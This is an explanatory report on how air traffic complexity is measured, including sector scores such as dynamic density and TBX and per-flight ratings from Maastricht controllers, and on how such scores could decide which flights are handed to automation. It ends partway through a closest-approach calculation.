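# Measuring situational complexity to decide which tasks AI should take over

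## How air traffic control works and how its tasks can be shared with machines

Air traffic complexity is a measure of how difficult a traffic situation is to handle. Researchers calculate it from features observable in radar data and flight plans, such as how many aircraft there are, how many are climbing or descending, and where their paths cross. They have worked on such measures since the 1960s, mainly to draw better boundaries between controllers' areas and to decide how many people a shift needs. More recently, some have used the scores to decide which flights a machine should control and which should stay with a person. Anyone who hands tasks to an AI system, meaning a learned model such as a language model agent, faces a similar choice. Air traffic control is useful for studying that choice because the work is well documented and the worst routine error is defined in miles and feet.

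### What an en-route controller does

Tower controllers direct an airliner's takeoff, approach controllers guide it away from the airport, and en-route controllers manage the long middle part of the flight. Airspace is divided into blocks called sectors, each handled by one controller or a pair. De Rooij's (2025) Delft doctoral dissertation, *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*, describes the arrangement at Maastricht, a centre that handles traffic above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and north-western Germany. Two people work each sector there. The executive controller talks to the pilots and has the final say, while the coordinating controller makes arrangements with neighbouring sectors and prepares the traffic. A controller would normally handle 20 to 25 flights at once in an area the size of two of the centre's sectors combined.

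A controller starts checking a flight for problems ahead while the previous sector still has control. The pilot then calls in on the new radio frequency and the controller accepts the flight. The controller issues clearances (instructions about route, heading or altitude) that keep the aircraft away from others and bring it to the point and level the next sector expects. Standing agreements between centres fix many of these exit points and levels. At the boundary the controller hands the flight over and the pilot changes frequency again. Little of this work is visible. *Integrated Task and Job Analysis of Air Traffic Controllers* (Kallus, Van Damme and Dittmann, 1999), a study of 36 en-route controllers at five European centres, describes planning and anticipation as the central mental work of the job, in which controllers build a picture of the traffic, project it forward and keep checking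 the projection against the radar.

Controllers must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or at least 1,000 feet apart vertically. Either distance is enough, so one airliner may pass directly over another. Separation is lost only when aircraft breach both minima at once, as the aviation safety encyclopedia SKYbrary explains in *Loss of Separation*. The minima vary with place and equipment. *Section 5. Radar Separation*, part of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rulebook, requires en-route controllers to keep aircraft 5 miles apart below 60,000 feet and 10 miles apart above, but allows 3 miles in some airspace with good radar coverage. At cruising heights, aircraft without certain equipment need 2,000 feet of vertical separation instead of 1,000, and *Loss of Separation* warns that a busy or distracted controller may forget this.

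Losses of separation also differ in severity. *IFR-IFR Loss of Separation*, an indicator form from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, grades them by dividing the distance the aircraft kept by the distance they should have kept, once horizontally and once vertically, and taking the higher result. If the minimums are 5 miles and 1,000 feet, two aircraft that pass 3 miles and 400 feet apart have kept 60% of one and 40% of the other, so they score 60%. ICAO counts scores under two thirds separately as more serious cases, and this is one of them. Because most losses of separation do not end in a collision, there are enough of them for safety researchers to count and use.

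A conflict is a forecast that two aircraft will lose separation unless someone issues a new instruction. Controllers have to make this forecast well in advance, because two airliners flying head-on at 480 knots each close 16 nautical miles a minute. Software alerts them about two minutes before a predicted loss of separation, and other tools forecast conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead.

To learn how controllers forecast conflicts themselves, de Rooij watched two of them at work for two hours each and combined these observations with earlier research. Controllers compare aircraft in pairs, starting with altitude because it rules out the most pairs with the least effort. If two flights are at different levels and neither will cross the other's, the controller can dismiss the pair. Otherwise the controller checks direction, since straight tracks that diverge cannot produce a conflict. The controller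 compares speeds only when both altitude and direction leave doubt, to see whether the two aircraft will reach the crossing point at the same time. A climbing or descending flight needs more attention than a level one because it passes through other flights' levels and its path is harder to project. Tracks that meet at a shallow angle are harder to judge than tracks that cross at right angles.

When a conflict looks likely, the controller may act or wait, because some conflicts disappear when the wind changes or other flights receive new instructions. Most conflicts that need action are routine, and the controller uses a solution that has worked many times before. An unusual conflict requires a new solution, which takes longer. The job is less orderly than this description suggests. When de Rooij later tried to time the separate steps in an experiment with ten controllers, this was difficult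 because experts skip some steps and do others at the same time.

### Complexity and workload

The difficulty of an air traffic control task can mean two things, which the research literature often confuses. *A Systematic Literature Review on Complexity–Safety Correlation Models Towards Safety-Conscious Arrival Management* (Förster and Fricke, 2024) treats complexity as an objective measure of how difficult the task is, and workload as the difficulty a particular controller perceives. The same twelve aircraft on the same routes have the same complexity whoever is on duty, but one controller may find them easy to handle while another struggles.

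This distinction comes from a model in *The Complexity Construct in Air Traffic Control*, an FAA review by Mogford, Guttman and colleagues (1995). In the model, traffic and sector layout create workload, but equipment, individual differences and strategy affect how much. One study in the review, from 1976, found that US controllers handled more aircraft while working at the same pace after they received a new automated radar system. Individual differences include skill, age and experience. Strategy matters because controllers change their methods as the pressure rises. A controller with time to spare may look for the most efficient route for each flight, whereas a busy one takes the first safe solution and resolves a conflict at once to avoid watching it. Workload can also affect traffic, because a controller who feels overloaded can refuse to accept more flights, which makes the sector less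 complex.

Mogford and colleagues are less strict about the boundary than later authors. They write that the controller defines complexity subjectively, through perception of the sector and its traffic, and that an empty sector has no complexity. This view is reasonable for understanding controllers, but it is hard to use when dividing work between a person and a machine, because software has no experience of effort to report. Observable features can go into a calculation whether the person or the machine handles the flight, so it makes sense here to define complexity by those features, as Förster and Fricke do.

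Researchers therefore have to measure whether complexity and workload go together. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely two quantities rise and fall together. Researchers in this field more often report R², the share of the variation in an outcome that a model accounts for, from 0 (none of it) to 1 (all of it). With one predictor and a straight-line model, R² is the correlation squared, so a correlation of 0.4 gives an R² of only 0.16.

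Förster and Fricke report a simulation study in which controllers rated their own workload on a five-point scale while researchers recorded up to 24 features of the traffic and of the controllers' activity. The best model for the ratings reached an R² of only 0.16. This could be because the features were poorly chosen, or because equipment, skill and strategy affect workload about as much as the 1995 model supposes. A single R² cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

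### Dividing functions or dividing flights

Computers in a control centre already attach flight plans to radar symbols and raise alerts. At Maastricht, they also mark unsafe options in the menu from which the controller picks an instruction. Controllers still choose the instructions themselves. De Rooij distinguishes two strategies for automating more of the work.

In function-based sharing, the machine does part of the work on every flight. Under European plans, automation would by about 2035 propose the best solution to each problem for the controller to accept or replace. In constraint-based sharing, the machine does all of the work on flights that meet conditions its designers set in advance, and the controller does all of the work on the rest. De Rooij compares the first approach to adaptive cruise control, which helps with one part of driving and leaves the steering to the driver, and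 the second to a robotaxi, which does all of the driving but only within certain districts.

De Rooij prefers the constraint-based strategy for en-route control, mainly because checking a machine's solutions takes so much effort. Before accepting a proposed solution, a controller has to find the two aircraft, project their paths and consider alternatives. This involves much of the work of solving the conflict and can take longer. The work also becomes serial, because the controller has to review what the machine has just done. If the machine handles whole flights instead, the two can work in parallel and it is always clear who is in charge of which aircraft. The strategy also skips the partly automated stages, where most problems arise according to de Rooij's reading of the research, partly because people who mainly supervise a machine become less alert. In one set of driving experiments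 that the dissertation cites, drivers had a higher workload with partial automation than when driving manually.

Function-based sharing has the advantage of being gradual. Engineers can start with easy functions, such as transferring a flight to the next sector, and controllers can learn to trust them one at a time. Surveys have found that controllers welcome machines that support their decisions but are wary of machines that make decisions for them. A tool that works on every flight helps with the difficult ones, where help is most useful. It also doesn't require anyone to certify that the machine can manage a flight from entry to exit.

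It also avoids a problem that constraint-based sharing creates. Flights in the same sector can conflict no matter who controls them, so there will be mixed conflicts, in which one aircraft belongs to the person and the other to the machine. Somebody has to resolve these, and a controller who has paid no attention to the machine's flights is poorly prepared to do so. De Rooij concedes that the controller and the machine can only approximate truly parallel work. The concept also leaves the controller responsible for every flight, including the delegated ones, which is likely to bring back some of the checking that the division was meant to remove.

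De Rooij's experiments test ways of dividing flights, but none compares that strategy with the other. The preference for dividing flights therefore rests on earlier research, much of it from outside air traffic control, with mixed findings. One air traffic study cited in the dissertation found that full automation led to worse overall performance than an intermediate level involving both person and machine. The dissertation concludes only that a combination of the two strategies may work best. The Maastricht centre plans a similar combination, with decision support for complex traffic and full automation of simple flights.

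Unlike function-based sharing, constraint-based sharing needs an allocation rule, which assigns each flight to the person or the machine. The rule can use complexity scores to make this assignment.

### Who changes the division

The division of work can stay fixed or change during a shift. Automation is adaptive if the system makes the change, adaptable if the person does, and hybrid if either can. This is separate from whether the work is divided by function or by flight. In de Rooij's first experiment, controllers could give any flight to the automation and take it back whenever they liked, so the division of work was constraint-based and adaptable.

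*Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes a digital assistant from the CODA project that takes on only non-critical support tasks and leaves aircraft separation entirely to the controller. The assistant switches between three modes based on the traffic, the task load and an estimate of the controller's readiness. In the most cautious mode, it monitors and informs. In the second, it recommends an action and waits for approval. In the third, it starts the task itself, but the controller can veto it. The paper reports a design and the conditions under which experts would accept it, so it does not show whether switching modes improves controllers' work.

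Adaptable automation is much easier to build than adaptive automation. But deciding what to delegate adds work, which tends to fall to people who are already busy. People also keep the interesting tasks for themselves, even when the machine would do them better. Adaptive automation makes the decision for them, but it has to change the level of automation at the right time. De Rooij describes a study in which a system reconsidered its level of automation every five minutes, based on controllers' brain activity and eye movements. Performance and satisfaction improved, but because the system had only two levels, the active one was often too high or too low. When de Rooij wrote in 2025, air traffic control still had no reliable way to time these changes.

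A complexity score could be used to make a suggestion to the controller or to trigger an automatic change. Before using it, one would want to know whether flights with high scores are harder to handle than flights with low ones.

A measure of complexity that predicts workload may not predict errors, because a controller can find a situation exhausting and still keep every aircraft separated. Förster and Fricke reviewed 72 publications in detail and found that most assumed workload or complexity was linked to safety, and only six tried to quantify the link.

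A complexity score that predicts errors may predict only human errors, because much of this research compares traffic features with the ratings and mistakes of people. A group of climbing and descending flights that tires a controller might be easy for software that calculates every path at once, while a single aircraft that departs from its flight plan might be easy for the controller and hard for the software. An allocation rule that sends all low-scoring flights to the machine assumes that flights easy for people are also easy for software.

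## How the complexity of a whole sector is measured

The simplest measure of a sector's complexity is the number of aircraft in it. In the United States, each sector has a limit called the monitor alert parameter, and software warns traffic managers when the predicted count exceeds it. For the real sectors discussed below, these limits are between 14 and 20 aircraft. The count is easy to predict and understand, so researchers use it as the baseline that other measures have to improve on.

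The weakness of an aircraft count is that it treats all aircraft alike. A quiet sector and a busy one might each contain twelve aircraft. In the quiet sector, all twelve are flying level and far apart. In the busy sector, three have just turned, four are climbing or descending, two are 8 nautical miles apart, and another two, still 30 miles apart, will lose separation unless the controller intervenes. The count is the same, but the busy sector gives the controller far more to do.

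### Dynamic density

A dynamic density score corrects the count by adding other traffic features to it, each multiplied by a weight. Laudeman, Shelden and colleagues (1998), in *Dynamic Density*, developed the original version at NASA. They asked five current and former controllers what makes traffic complex and settled on eight features that a computer could calculate from radar data. The formula is a plain weighted sum:

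dynamic density = w₁ × feature 1 + w₂ × feature 2 + … + w₈ × feature 8 + w₉ × aircraft count

Each feature is a number of aircraft, which the software counts every two minutes. Laudeman and colleagues obtained one set of weights by statistical fitting and another by surveying 65 controllers.

| Number of aircraft that… | Fitted weight | Survey weight |
|---|---|---|
| are in the sector | 0.79 | 1.00 |
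| turned by more than 15 degrees | 2.17 | 2.40 |
| changed speed by more than 10 knots or Mach 0.02 | 0.15 (dropped) | 2.45 |
| changed altitude by more than 750 feet | 0.88 | 2.94 |
| have their nearest neighbour 0–5 miles away | 1.02 | 2.45 |
| have their nearest neighbour 5–10 miles away | 1.18 | 1.83 |
| have a predicted conflict with an aircraft 0–25 miles away | 0.10 (dropped) | 4.00 |
| have a predicted conflict with an aircraft 25–40 miles away | 1.85 | 3.00 |
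| have a predicted conflict with an aircraft 40–70 miles away | 1.85 | 2.11 |

With the fitted weights, the quiet sector scores 12 × 0.79 = 9.5. The busy sector scores the same 9.5 plus 6.5 for the turns (3 × 2.17), 3.5 for the climbs and descents (4 × 0.88), 2.4 for the two aircraft flying close together (2 × 1.18) and 3.7 for the predicted conflict (2 × 1.85). Its total is 25.6, or 2.7 times the quiet sector's score for the same number of aircraft.

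Laudeman and colleagues obtained the fitted weights by regression, a statistical method, with the controllers' activity as the outcome to predict. Observers sat behind controllers at four high-altitude Denver sectors for a total of 24.5 hours and recorded radio exchanges and certain actions at the radar display. The regression then found the weights that minimized the sum of the squared differences between the score and the activity across the two-minute intervals.

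The count alone gave an average R² of 0.33 across the observation periods. Adding the eight features, each with a weight of 1, raised this to 0.55. Most of the benefit seems to have come from choosing sensible features, because fitting their weights helped much less. When the researchers fitted the weights on half of the intervals and tested them on the other half, the score reached an R² of 0.50, against 0.45 with equal weights. The equal-weight figure is lower in this test probably because it mixed intervals from different sectors and days.

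The two columns of weights differ most for predicted conflicts between aircraft less than 25 miles apart. Controllers rated these as the most demanding feature, but the regression gave them almost no weight. Laudeman and colleagues suggest that this is because such conflicts were rare, since controllers usually act before the aircraft get that close. A fitted weight therefore depends on the recorded traffic, and a feature that is very demanding but rare can drop out of the formula. The score can then miss situations that a machine should not handle.

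Activity is also an imperfect substitute for workload. In bad weather, nearly every pilot asked the Denver controllers how smooth the ride ahead was, which kept the radio busy but did not show up in the radar data. Other studies have fitted the weights to controllers' ratings instead. Every few minutes, a controller rates the traffic, typically from 1 to 7, and software calculates the features for the same moment. The regression is the same as before, except that the outcome is the rating.

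Kopardekar and Magyarits, in a 2002 paper also called *Dynamic Density*, collected more than 6,400 such ratings by showing 72 controllers and supervisors replays of traffic from 36 sectors at four US centres. They combined the features of four earlier scores, including NASA's, into a single score. The combined score correlated at 0.62 with the ratings (an R² of 0.39), compared with 0.48 (an R² of 0.23) for the count. It also made smaller errors than the count on twelve traffic samples held out of the fitting. It did best in Denver and worst in Cleveland.

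Kopardekar, Schwartz and colleagues (2009) studied Cleveland's airspace again in *Airspace Complexity Measurement*, this time with controllers who handled the traffic themselves in a simulator and rated its complexity every five minutes. A new formula with 17 features reached an R² of 0.69, against 0.46 for the aircraft count. In the earlier study, the Cleveland figures were 0.32 and 0.13. The count improved almost as much as the formula, so the new formula is not the only reason for the rise. Kopardekar and colleagues think that more accurate data may explain this, or that raters were now controlling the traffic instead of watching it. The formula's weights were fitted to the same 693 ratings on which it reached 0.69, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new traffic.

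In *Subjective Air Traffic Complexity Estimation Using Artificial Neural Networks*, Andraši, Radišić and colleagues found that neural networks predicted controllers' complexity ratings no better than linear regression, which had reached an R² of about 0.69, even though neural networks can capture how features make each other worse and a simple sum cannot. They used 1,997 ratings from ten Croatian controllers in a simulator. They attributed the remaining error to inconsistent ratings, both between controllers and by the same controller at different times. If two controllers rate the same traffic differently, no formula based on the traffic alone can match both. Ratings were also missing where they would have been most useful. Of the 253 missing ratings, 57 were missing because participants could not finish the hardest scenarios, and some others because participants were too absorbed in the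 traffic to answer.

### TBX, an adjusted aircraft count

Planners need to know a sector's complexity before the traffic arrives, which is harder than calculating it afterwards. Sridhar, Sheth and Grabbe (1998), in *Airspace Complexity and its Application in Air Traffic Management*, forecast NASA's dynamic density for a sector near the edge of the Dallas/Fort Worth centre's airspace. The forecasts were accurate five minutes ahead but poor at 20 minutes, mainly because the software had no data on aircraft still far outside the centre's airspace. Adding those data improved the forecasts considerably. Masalonis, Callaham and Wanke (2003), in *Dynamic Density and Complexity Metrics*, checked which features could be forecast up to two hours ahead and kept only twelve.

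Prevot and Lee, in *Trajectory-Based Complexity (TBX)*, raise a more practical objection to dynamic density: a manager who sees a high score can't easily tell what to do about it. Their own score, developed at NASA, reads like an aircraft count. Experts first define nominal conditions, under which the count is a good guide to workload. In their simulations, these are a sector 100 miles square in which 20% of the aircraft are climbing or descending and none is heading into bad weather. The software then adjusts the count for departures from these conditions:

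TBX = count × (product of the primary adjustments) + nominal count × sum of [weight × (secondary adjustment − 1)]

The primary adjustments are for weather and sector size, and the secondary ones are for climbs and descents, conflicts and aircraft equipment. Every adjustment equals 1 under nominal conditions, so TBX equals the number of aircraft. A sector with half the nominal volume gets a score about 11% higher. If the number of aircraft heading into bad weather is half the sector's limit, the weather adjustment doubles the count. In one simulation of Kansas City airspace, a sector with 18 aircraft and a storm had a TBX of 22, meaning the traffic would feel to the controller like 22 aircraft in ordinary conditions. A manager can compare this number directly with the sector's limit and move a few flights elsewhere if necessary.

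Prevot and Lee needed such a score because they were simulating a future in which some aircraft have datalink and others only voice radio. A controller using voice radio speaks each instruction and listens to the pilot's reply. Datalink lets the controller send the instruction digitally to the aircraft's flight computer, and software handles the change of radio frequency at the sector boundary. Earlier experience suggested a controller could manage about 24 aircraft if all had datalink and 18 if none did, so Prevot and Lee assumed that a voice-only aircraft takes about a third more work than one with datalink.

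Lee and Prevot, in *Prediction of Traffic Complexity and Controller Workload in Mixed Equipage NextGen Environments*, tested this in four simulated sectors, where eight participants rated their workload from 1 to 6 every five minutes. When 10% of the aircraft had datalink, the average sector contained 16 aircraft and the average workload rating was 4.0. When 90% had it, the average sector contained 18 aircraft, but the average rating fell to 2.6. Workload correlated at −0.913 with aircraft count and +0.967 with TBX.

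These correlations are weaker evidence than they look because, judging by the significance levels in the paper, each rests on only six averaged values. The experiment also helped to produce the negative correlation, because planners rerouted flights whenever TBX was going to exceed the limit. Voice-only aircraft raise TBX more, so planners kept the aircraft count lower in the runs where each aircraft took more work. The comparison of averages is still good evidence that the aircraft count is misleading when equipment is mixed, since controllers found 16 mostly voice-only aircraft harder than 18 mostly datalink ones. But TBX fell only from 22 to 20 while workload fell by about a third, and Lee and Prevot conclude that the score should distinguish more sharply between the two kinds of aircraft.

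A simulation of Cleveland airspace in July 2011 shows how TBX can go wrong. Some datalink aircraft flew in one-way corridors, and the designers assumed that controllers could practically ignore them, so their formula largely removed these aircraft from the count. In a sector with two corridors, TBX was then far too low compared with the controllers' ratings. Controllers could ignore only about half of the corridor flights, those that had no other traffic crossing their corridor and did not have to leave it within the sector. The plain aircraft count was too high, exceeding the limit for long periods while workload stayed manageable. Prevot and Lee corrected the formula after the study, and the revised scores matched the ratings much better, though these were the same ratings that had revealed the mistake.

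### Measures that need no ratings

Some researchers calculate complexity from the paths of the aircraft instead of using ratings. Prandini, Putta and Hu, in *Air traffic complexity in future Air Traffic Management systems*, say one of the strongest reasons to do so is that workload is hard to measure reliably. One of several path-based measures, in *Describing airspace complexity*, defines complexity as the control activity needed to accommodate a disturbance, such as one more aircraft entering the airspace. According to Prandini and colleagues, the result depends heavily on which software solves the conflicts.

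Graph strength, which Isufaj and colleagues proposed in 2021, is a simpler geometric measure that needs no human ratings. It treats traffic as a network, with a link between any two aircraft that are fairly close together. The link's value rises from 0 at the edge of this range to 1 at the separation minimum. An aircraft's strength is the sum of its links' values, so links of 0.8 and 0.5 give it a strength of 1.3. The sector's score is the average strength of all its aircraft.

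*Air Traffic Controller Task Demand via Graph Neural Networks* (Henderson, Gould and colleagues, 2025) tests this measure on a busy sector over London, linking aircraft less than 48 miles and 4,400 feet apart. The measure had a correlation of 0.51 with the number of instructions the controller issued in the next ten minutes, and 0.80 with the number of aircraft. Three related network measures also correlated more strongly with the aircraft count than with the instructions. These results give little sign that geometry alone improves on counting aircraft.

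Geometric scores based on the distances between aircraft don't account for work the controller has already done. At around 10:40 one morning, a few aircraft were flying in tight clusters and the scores were high. But all of these aircraft already had permission to climb or descend to the levels at which they would leave the sector, and the controller issued only five instructions in the next ten minutes. Just after 12:00, with seven aircraft under control and two about to enter, the controller issued 26.

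Henderson and colleagues' own measure includes this information. It uses a graph neural network, a model that learns from data arranged as a network. Each aircraft is described by its position, speed, level, remaining climb or descent and other features. Two aircraft are linked if the ranges of altitude they may still occupy overlap. The model twice updates its description of each aircraft with information from the aircraft linked to it, then predicts how many heading, level and speed instructions the controller will issue in the next ten minutes. The researchers trained it on snapshots of traffic from July to September 2019 and held back one week in August for testing.

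In that week, the model's predictions were off by 1.83 instructions on average. A simple rule that predicts one instruction for every aircraft not yet cleared to its exit level was off by 3.44, but two standard regression methods that used only each aircraft's own features came very close to the model, at 1.86 and 1.87. The graph network's advantage appeared mainly in the busiest situations, those with twelve or more instructions, where its typical underestimate was 2.0 instructions, compared with 3.6 and 3.9 for the regression methods. Henderson and colleagues attribute this to training the network on more examples of busy situations, so the advantage may not come from including the links between aircraft.

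To turn the predictions into a complexity score, the researchers remove one aircraft at a time from the snapshot and rerun the model. If the model predicts nine instructions with an aircraft and seven without it, that aircraft scores two. The sector's score is the sum of these individual scores. It had a correlation of 0.91 with the number of instructions actually issued. The UK's existing planning tool calculates complexity as a weighted sum, with weights set separately for each sector. Its score had a correlation of 0.76 with the instructions issued and 0.94 with the traffic count, so it was almost a copy of the count. Henderson and colleagues don't report how well the traffic count alone, the usual baseline, tracks the instructions, so it is unknown how much the new score improves on it.

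The comparison also favours the new score because its model was trained to predict instructions and the other measures were not. Nobody in the study rated workload. The study acknowledges that a controller can resolve a difficult situation with a few well-chosen instructions, in which case the instruction count understates the difficulty. *Air Traffic Controller Workload Level Prediction using Conformalized Dynamical Graph Learning* (Pang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes a graph network trained on workload ratings from retired controllers in simulations of approaches to Phoenix. The network predicted the ratings more accurately than models based on hand-picked traffic features, although approach control is different work from en-route control.

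### Why weights fail in other sectors

Fitted weights partly reflect where researchers collected the data. Turns received the highest weight in Denver, which Laudeman and colleagues think is because controllers there had to turn many arriving flights towards the airport. Speed changes received almost no weight, but could matter a lot in a low-altitude sector where arrivals slow down. Henderson and colleagues' network may have a similar limitation. An aircraft's horizontal position was among its most important inputs, which suggests that the network learned where trouble tends to arise in the one London sector they studied. They have not yet tested it on another sector.

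Overlap between features makes the problem worse. Aircraft that are changing altitude are often changing speed too, and how regression splits the weight between features that occur together depends on the local traffic and on what else is in the formula. The number of aircraft with a neighbour within 5 miles has a weight of +1.02 in the Denver formula and −0.41 in the 2009 Cleveland formula. Climbing aircraft also have a negative weight in the Cleveland formula, although hardly any controller would say that climbs make traffic easier. Such a formula can fit its own data well, but its weights don't measure how much difficulty each feature adds, and its errors may be large in a sector with a different mix of traffic.

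New tools change the weights even if the sector stays the same. Datalink removed much of the talking that each additional aircraft requires, and software that finds conflicts should likewise reduce the work that each conflict causes. *Experimental Studies of Cognitively Based Air Traffic Control Complexity Metrics* (Li and Hansman, 2009) concludes that existing scores need to be calibrated for the actual sector and procedures. TBX is easier to adapt because experts can change its settings without collecting thousands of ratings, but the corridor simulation shows that the experts' guesses need testing too.

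The weights in a sector score may no longer be accurate once the score is used to divide work between people and machines. Researchers fitted them while controllers handled every flight, and the controllers' work changes when automation takes over some flights.

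## How the complexity of a single flight is measured

A sector score can show that a sector is too busy, but not which of its flights to hand to automation. De Rooij gives the example of a sector that is busiest in the middle. One flight crosses the middle at an altitude no other aircraft uses, stays level and has no conflict ahead, so the controller has almost nothing to do for it. It is a basic flight, meaning its complexity is low enough for automation to handle. Another flight may avoid the middle and still be difficult because it has to descend through other flights' levels and across their routes. A storm or an emergency may also affect only some of the flights in a sector.

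A sector score hides these differences because it adds everything up. The busy sector in the dynamic density example scored 25.6, but at least one of its twelve aircraft contributed only 0.79, the baseline amount for every aircraft. Henderson and colleagues' score can be broken down by aircraft, but researchers need controllers' judgements of individual flights to check the score for each one. De Rooij's group found no such data and collected their own.

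After discussions with controllers and experts at Maastricht, the researchers expected a flight's complexity to depend on how much attention it needs and how hard it is to control. A flight needs more attention if its route winds, its climb is hard to predict, or it may come close to many other flights. It is harder to control if its conflicts have no easy solution, if one instruction will require others later, or if there is little room to manoeuvre.

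### What fifteen controllers agreed on

Fifteen Maastricht controllers with an average of 16 years' experience took part, five from each of three sector groups. Each worked only with a sector they were qualified to control. The background traffic in each sector came from a single radar snapshot taken on 23 March 2022, with 26 flights in Brussels West, 22 in DECO East and 15 in Münster. The researchers added one flight to the snapshot and varied its position and exit conditions to make 36 scenarios per sector. Because the background traffic in a sector stayed the same, differences between its scenarios came from the added flight and its relation to the others.

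The scenarios were still pictures. In each one, the controller first marked the relevant flights, meaning those to take into account when handling the added flight. The controller then rated, from 0 to 100, how complex it would be to guide the added flight to its exit.

In de Rooij, Stienstra and colleagues' *Contributing Factors to Flight-Centric Complexity in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2023), all five controllers in a sector gave the same answer, relevant or not relevant, for 84–88% of the flights. The vote counts show that much of this agreement was about flights that plainly didn't matter. The table counts each background flight once per scenario.

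| Controllers who marked the flight | Number of flights |
|---|---|
| None | 1,860 |
| One | 132 |
| Two | 59 |
| Three | 68 |
| Four | 60 |
| All five | 89 |

Of the 408 flights that at least one controller marked, all five marked only 89 (22%). But when one controller marked a flight, a randomly chosen colleague in the same sector had also marked it in about 66% of cases, compared with about 10% if each controller had marked the same number of flights at random.

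The controllers disagreed partly because they used different criteria for marking flights. Several marked every flight that would lose separation with the added flight if nobody acted, while others left out conflicts with an obvious solution. Some also marked flights that posed no danger themselves but blocked a possible solution to a conflict. One Brussels controller marked 180 flights over the 36 scenarios and another marked 64. De Rooij suspects that the briefing may not have been clear enough about what to mark.

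### Predicting the marks and the ratings

The researchers then trained a model to predict which flights controllers would mark. They used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. The inputs for each background flight included its current distance from the added flight, how close the two would come, and whether they might ever be at the same altitude.

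Among the flights on which all five controllers agreed, the model found 79 of the 89 relevant ones and wrongly flagged 8 others. Its recall, the share of relevant flights that it found, was 0.89, and its precision, the share of flagged flights that were relevant, was 0.91. The F1 score, a kind of average of the two that is high only if both are high, was 0.90. The F1 score is more informative than the model's accuracy of 99%, because a model that never flagged anything would still have classified 95% of these flights correctly.

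The score fell to 0.83 when the researchers included every flight and took the majority's answer as correct. Even that test was fairly easy, because the same background flights appeared in all 36 scenarios of a sector. The researchers did not test the model on a new day's traffic.

The most important feature was how close the two flights would come, followed by whether their altitudes overlapped. When a flight's altitudes did not overlap with those of the added flight, controllers marked it in only 17 of 4,492 cases. Whether the other flight was climbing or descending made hardly any difference to the model. Yet *Relating Air Traffic Controller Perceived Complexity to Characteristics of Individual En-Route Flights* (Stienstra, 2022), a master's thesis on the same experiment, concludes that controllers considered a flight more complex if it had to change level. These findings can both be true,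 because a flight that changes level passes through more altitudes and so overlaps with more flights, which means the overlap feature already includes much of the effect of changing level.

Controllers tended to give higher ratings when they marked more flights as relevant, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau-b) of 0.547. For individual controllers it ranged from 0.38 to 0.80. Tau-b is based on how often, when two ratings are compared, the higher one belongs to the case with more relevant flights. Unlike the correlations in the previous sections, it can't be squared to obtain an R².

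Finally, the researchers tried to predict the ratings themselves. They trained a second model on fourteen controllers, tested it on the fifteenth, and repeated this until each controller had been left out once. They first put the controllers' ratings on a common scale, so that a habit of giving high or low numbers would not count as an error. The model reached an R² of only 0.16.

### Why the ratings were so hard to predict

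An R² of 0.16 is surprisingly low given the high agreement and the F1 of 0.90. Part of the reason is that the F1 was calculated on easier cases, after the researchers left out the 319 flights on which the controllers disagreed. They could not do the same for the ratings, because a rating depends on all the flights a controller had in mind, including those that colleagues ignored.

Knowing which flights are relevant also doesn't tell you how difficult they are. In most scenarios, four or more controllers agreed on only one relevant flight, but the ratings still varied. One relevant flight might require a single change of altitude, while another might require the controller to turn the added flight off its route, watch it for several minutes and then turn it back. De Rooij says the model's features left out this kind of follow-up work. The features were also calculated as if every aircraft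 would fly straight on, although a few had planned turns.

The correlation of 0.547 is a less demanding measure than the R² because it depends only on getting the ratings in roughly the right order, whereas the R² depends on how closely the model predicted their size. The researchers also dropped the scenarios in which a controller had marked no flights, because the model's features described the marked flights. These scenarios tended to receive low ratings, so dropping them removed an easy contrast between simple and difficult cases.

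The ratings are probably inconsistent too, as they were in Andraši and colleagues' experiment. De Rooij and colleagues add that some controllers may have rated the whole sector instead of the added flight. The experiment can't show how much this mattered, because when controllers saw nine of the scenarios again, their first ratings were still on the screen.

Even 0.16 is too favourable in one respect, because the model was told which flights the left-out controller had marked. A system that allocates flights before they enter the sector would also have to predict which flights the controller would mark.

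De Rooij concludes that controllers reliably identified the flights at either end of the complexity scale and that an allocation rule may not need tailoring to each controller. The evidence for this is much better for relevant flights than for ratings, because the study measured agreement between controllers only on which flights were relevant. The study also asked controllers how comfortable they would be leaving the added flight to automation, which would have helped to decide which flights count as basic, but a technical fault destroyed most of the answers. The remaining answers suggest that controllers became reluctant at about their own average complexity rating.

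### A filter for relevant flights

Kumbhar, Lyu and Borst (2024), in *Determining Flight Complexity and Relevance*, used the Brussels data from this experiment to build a simpler tool. Their filter takes one flight and lists the others that are relevant to it. Unlike the gradient boosting model, it uses a few fixed rules, so a controller can see why it included a flight. The rules follow the order in which controllers usually compare aircraft:

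1. **Altitude.** The filter compares the flights' current, target and exit levels. If one flight stays at 35,000 feet and the other at 37,000, they do not overlap and the second is irrelevant. If the second has to descend to 33,000 feet before it leaves the sector, it will pass through 35,000 and the filter keeps it.
2. **Path.** The filter checks whether the two flights' paths cross, converge or run close together. It drops pairs that are moving apart.
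3. **Time.** The filter calculates when the two aircraft will be closest and how far apart they will be at that moment.

The filter runs the path and time checks in two ways. The first assumes that both aircraft keep their present direction and speed, while the second uses their planned routes and the times they should reach each point. A flight is relevant if it passes either version.

Verkade (2026), in *Developing a complexity-based flight allocator*, which uses the filter to divide flights between a person and automation, lists these limits:

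| Check | Limit |
|---|---|
| Current distance between the aircraft | 160 miles |
| How far ahead the straight-line version looks | 10 minutes |
| Time until the closest approach, straight-line version | 11 minutes |
| Distance at the closest approach, straight-line version | 12 miles |
| Distance at the closest approach, planned-route version | 12 miles |

Kumbhar and colleagues looked 11 minutes ahead. With Verkade's 10 minutes, the 11-minute limit no longer seems to have any effect.

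### Calculating the closest approach

The closest approach of two aircraft that fly straight on at constant speed takes only a short calculation. Let x and y be how many miles aircraft B is east and north of aircraft A. Let u and v be B's eastward and northward speed minus A's, in knots (nautical miles per hour). After t hours, B will be x + ut miles east and y + vt miles north of A. By Pythagoras, the distance between them is then:

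distance = √[(x + ut)² + (y + vt)²]

This distance is smallest at:

t = −(xu + yv) / (u² + v²)

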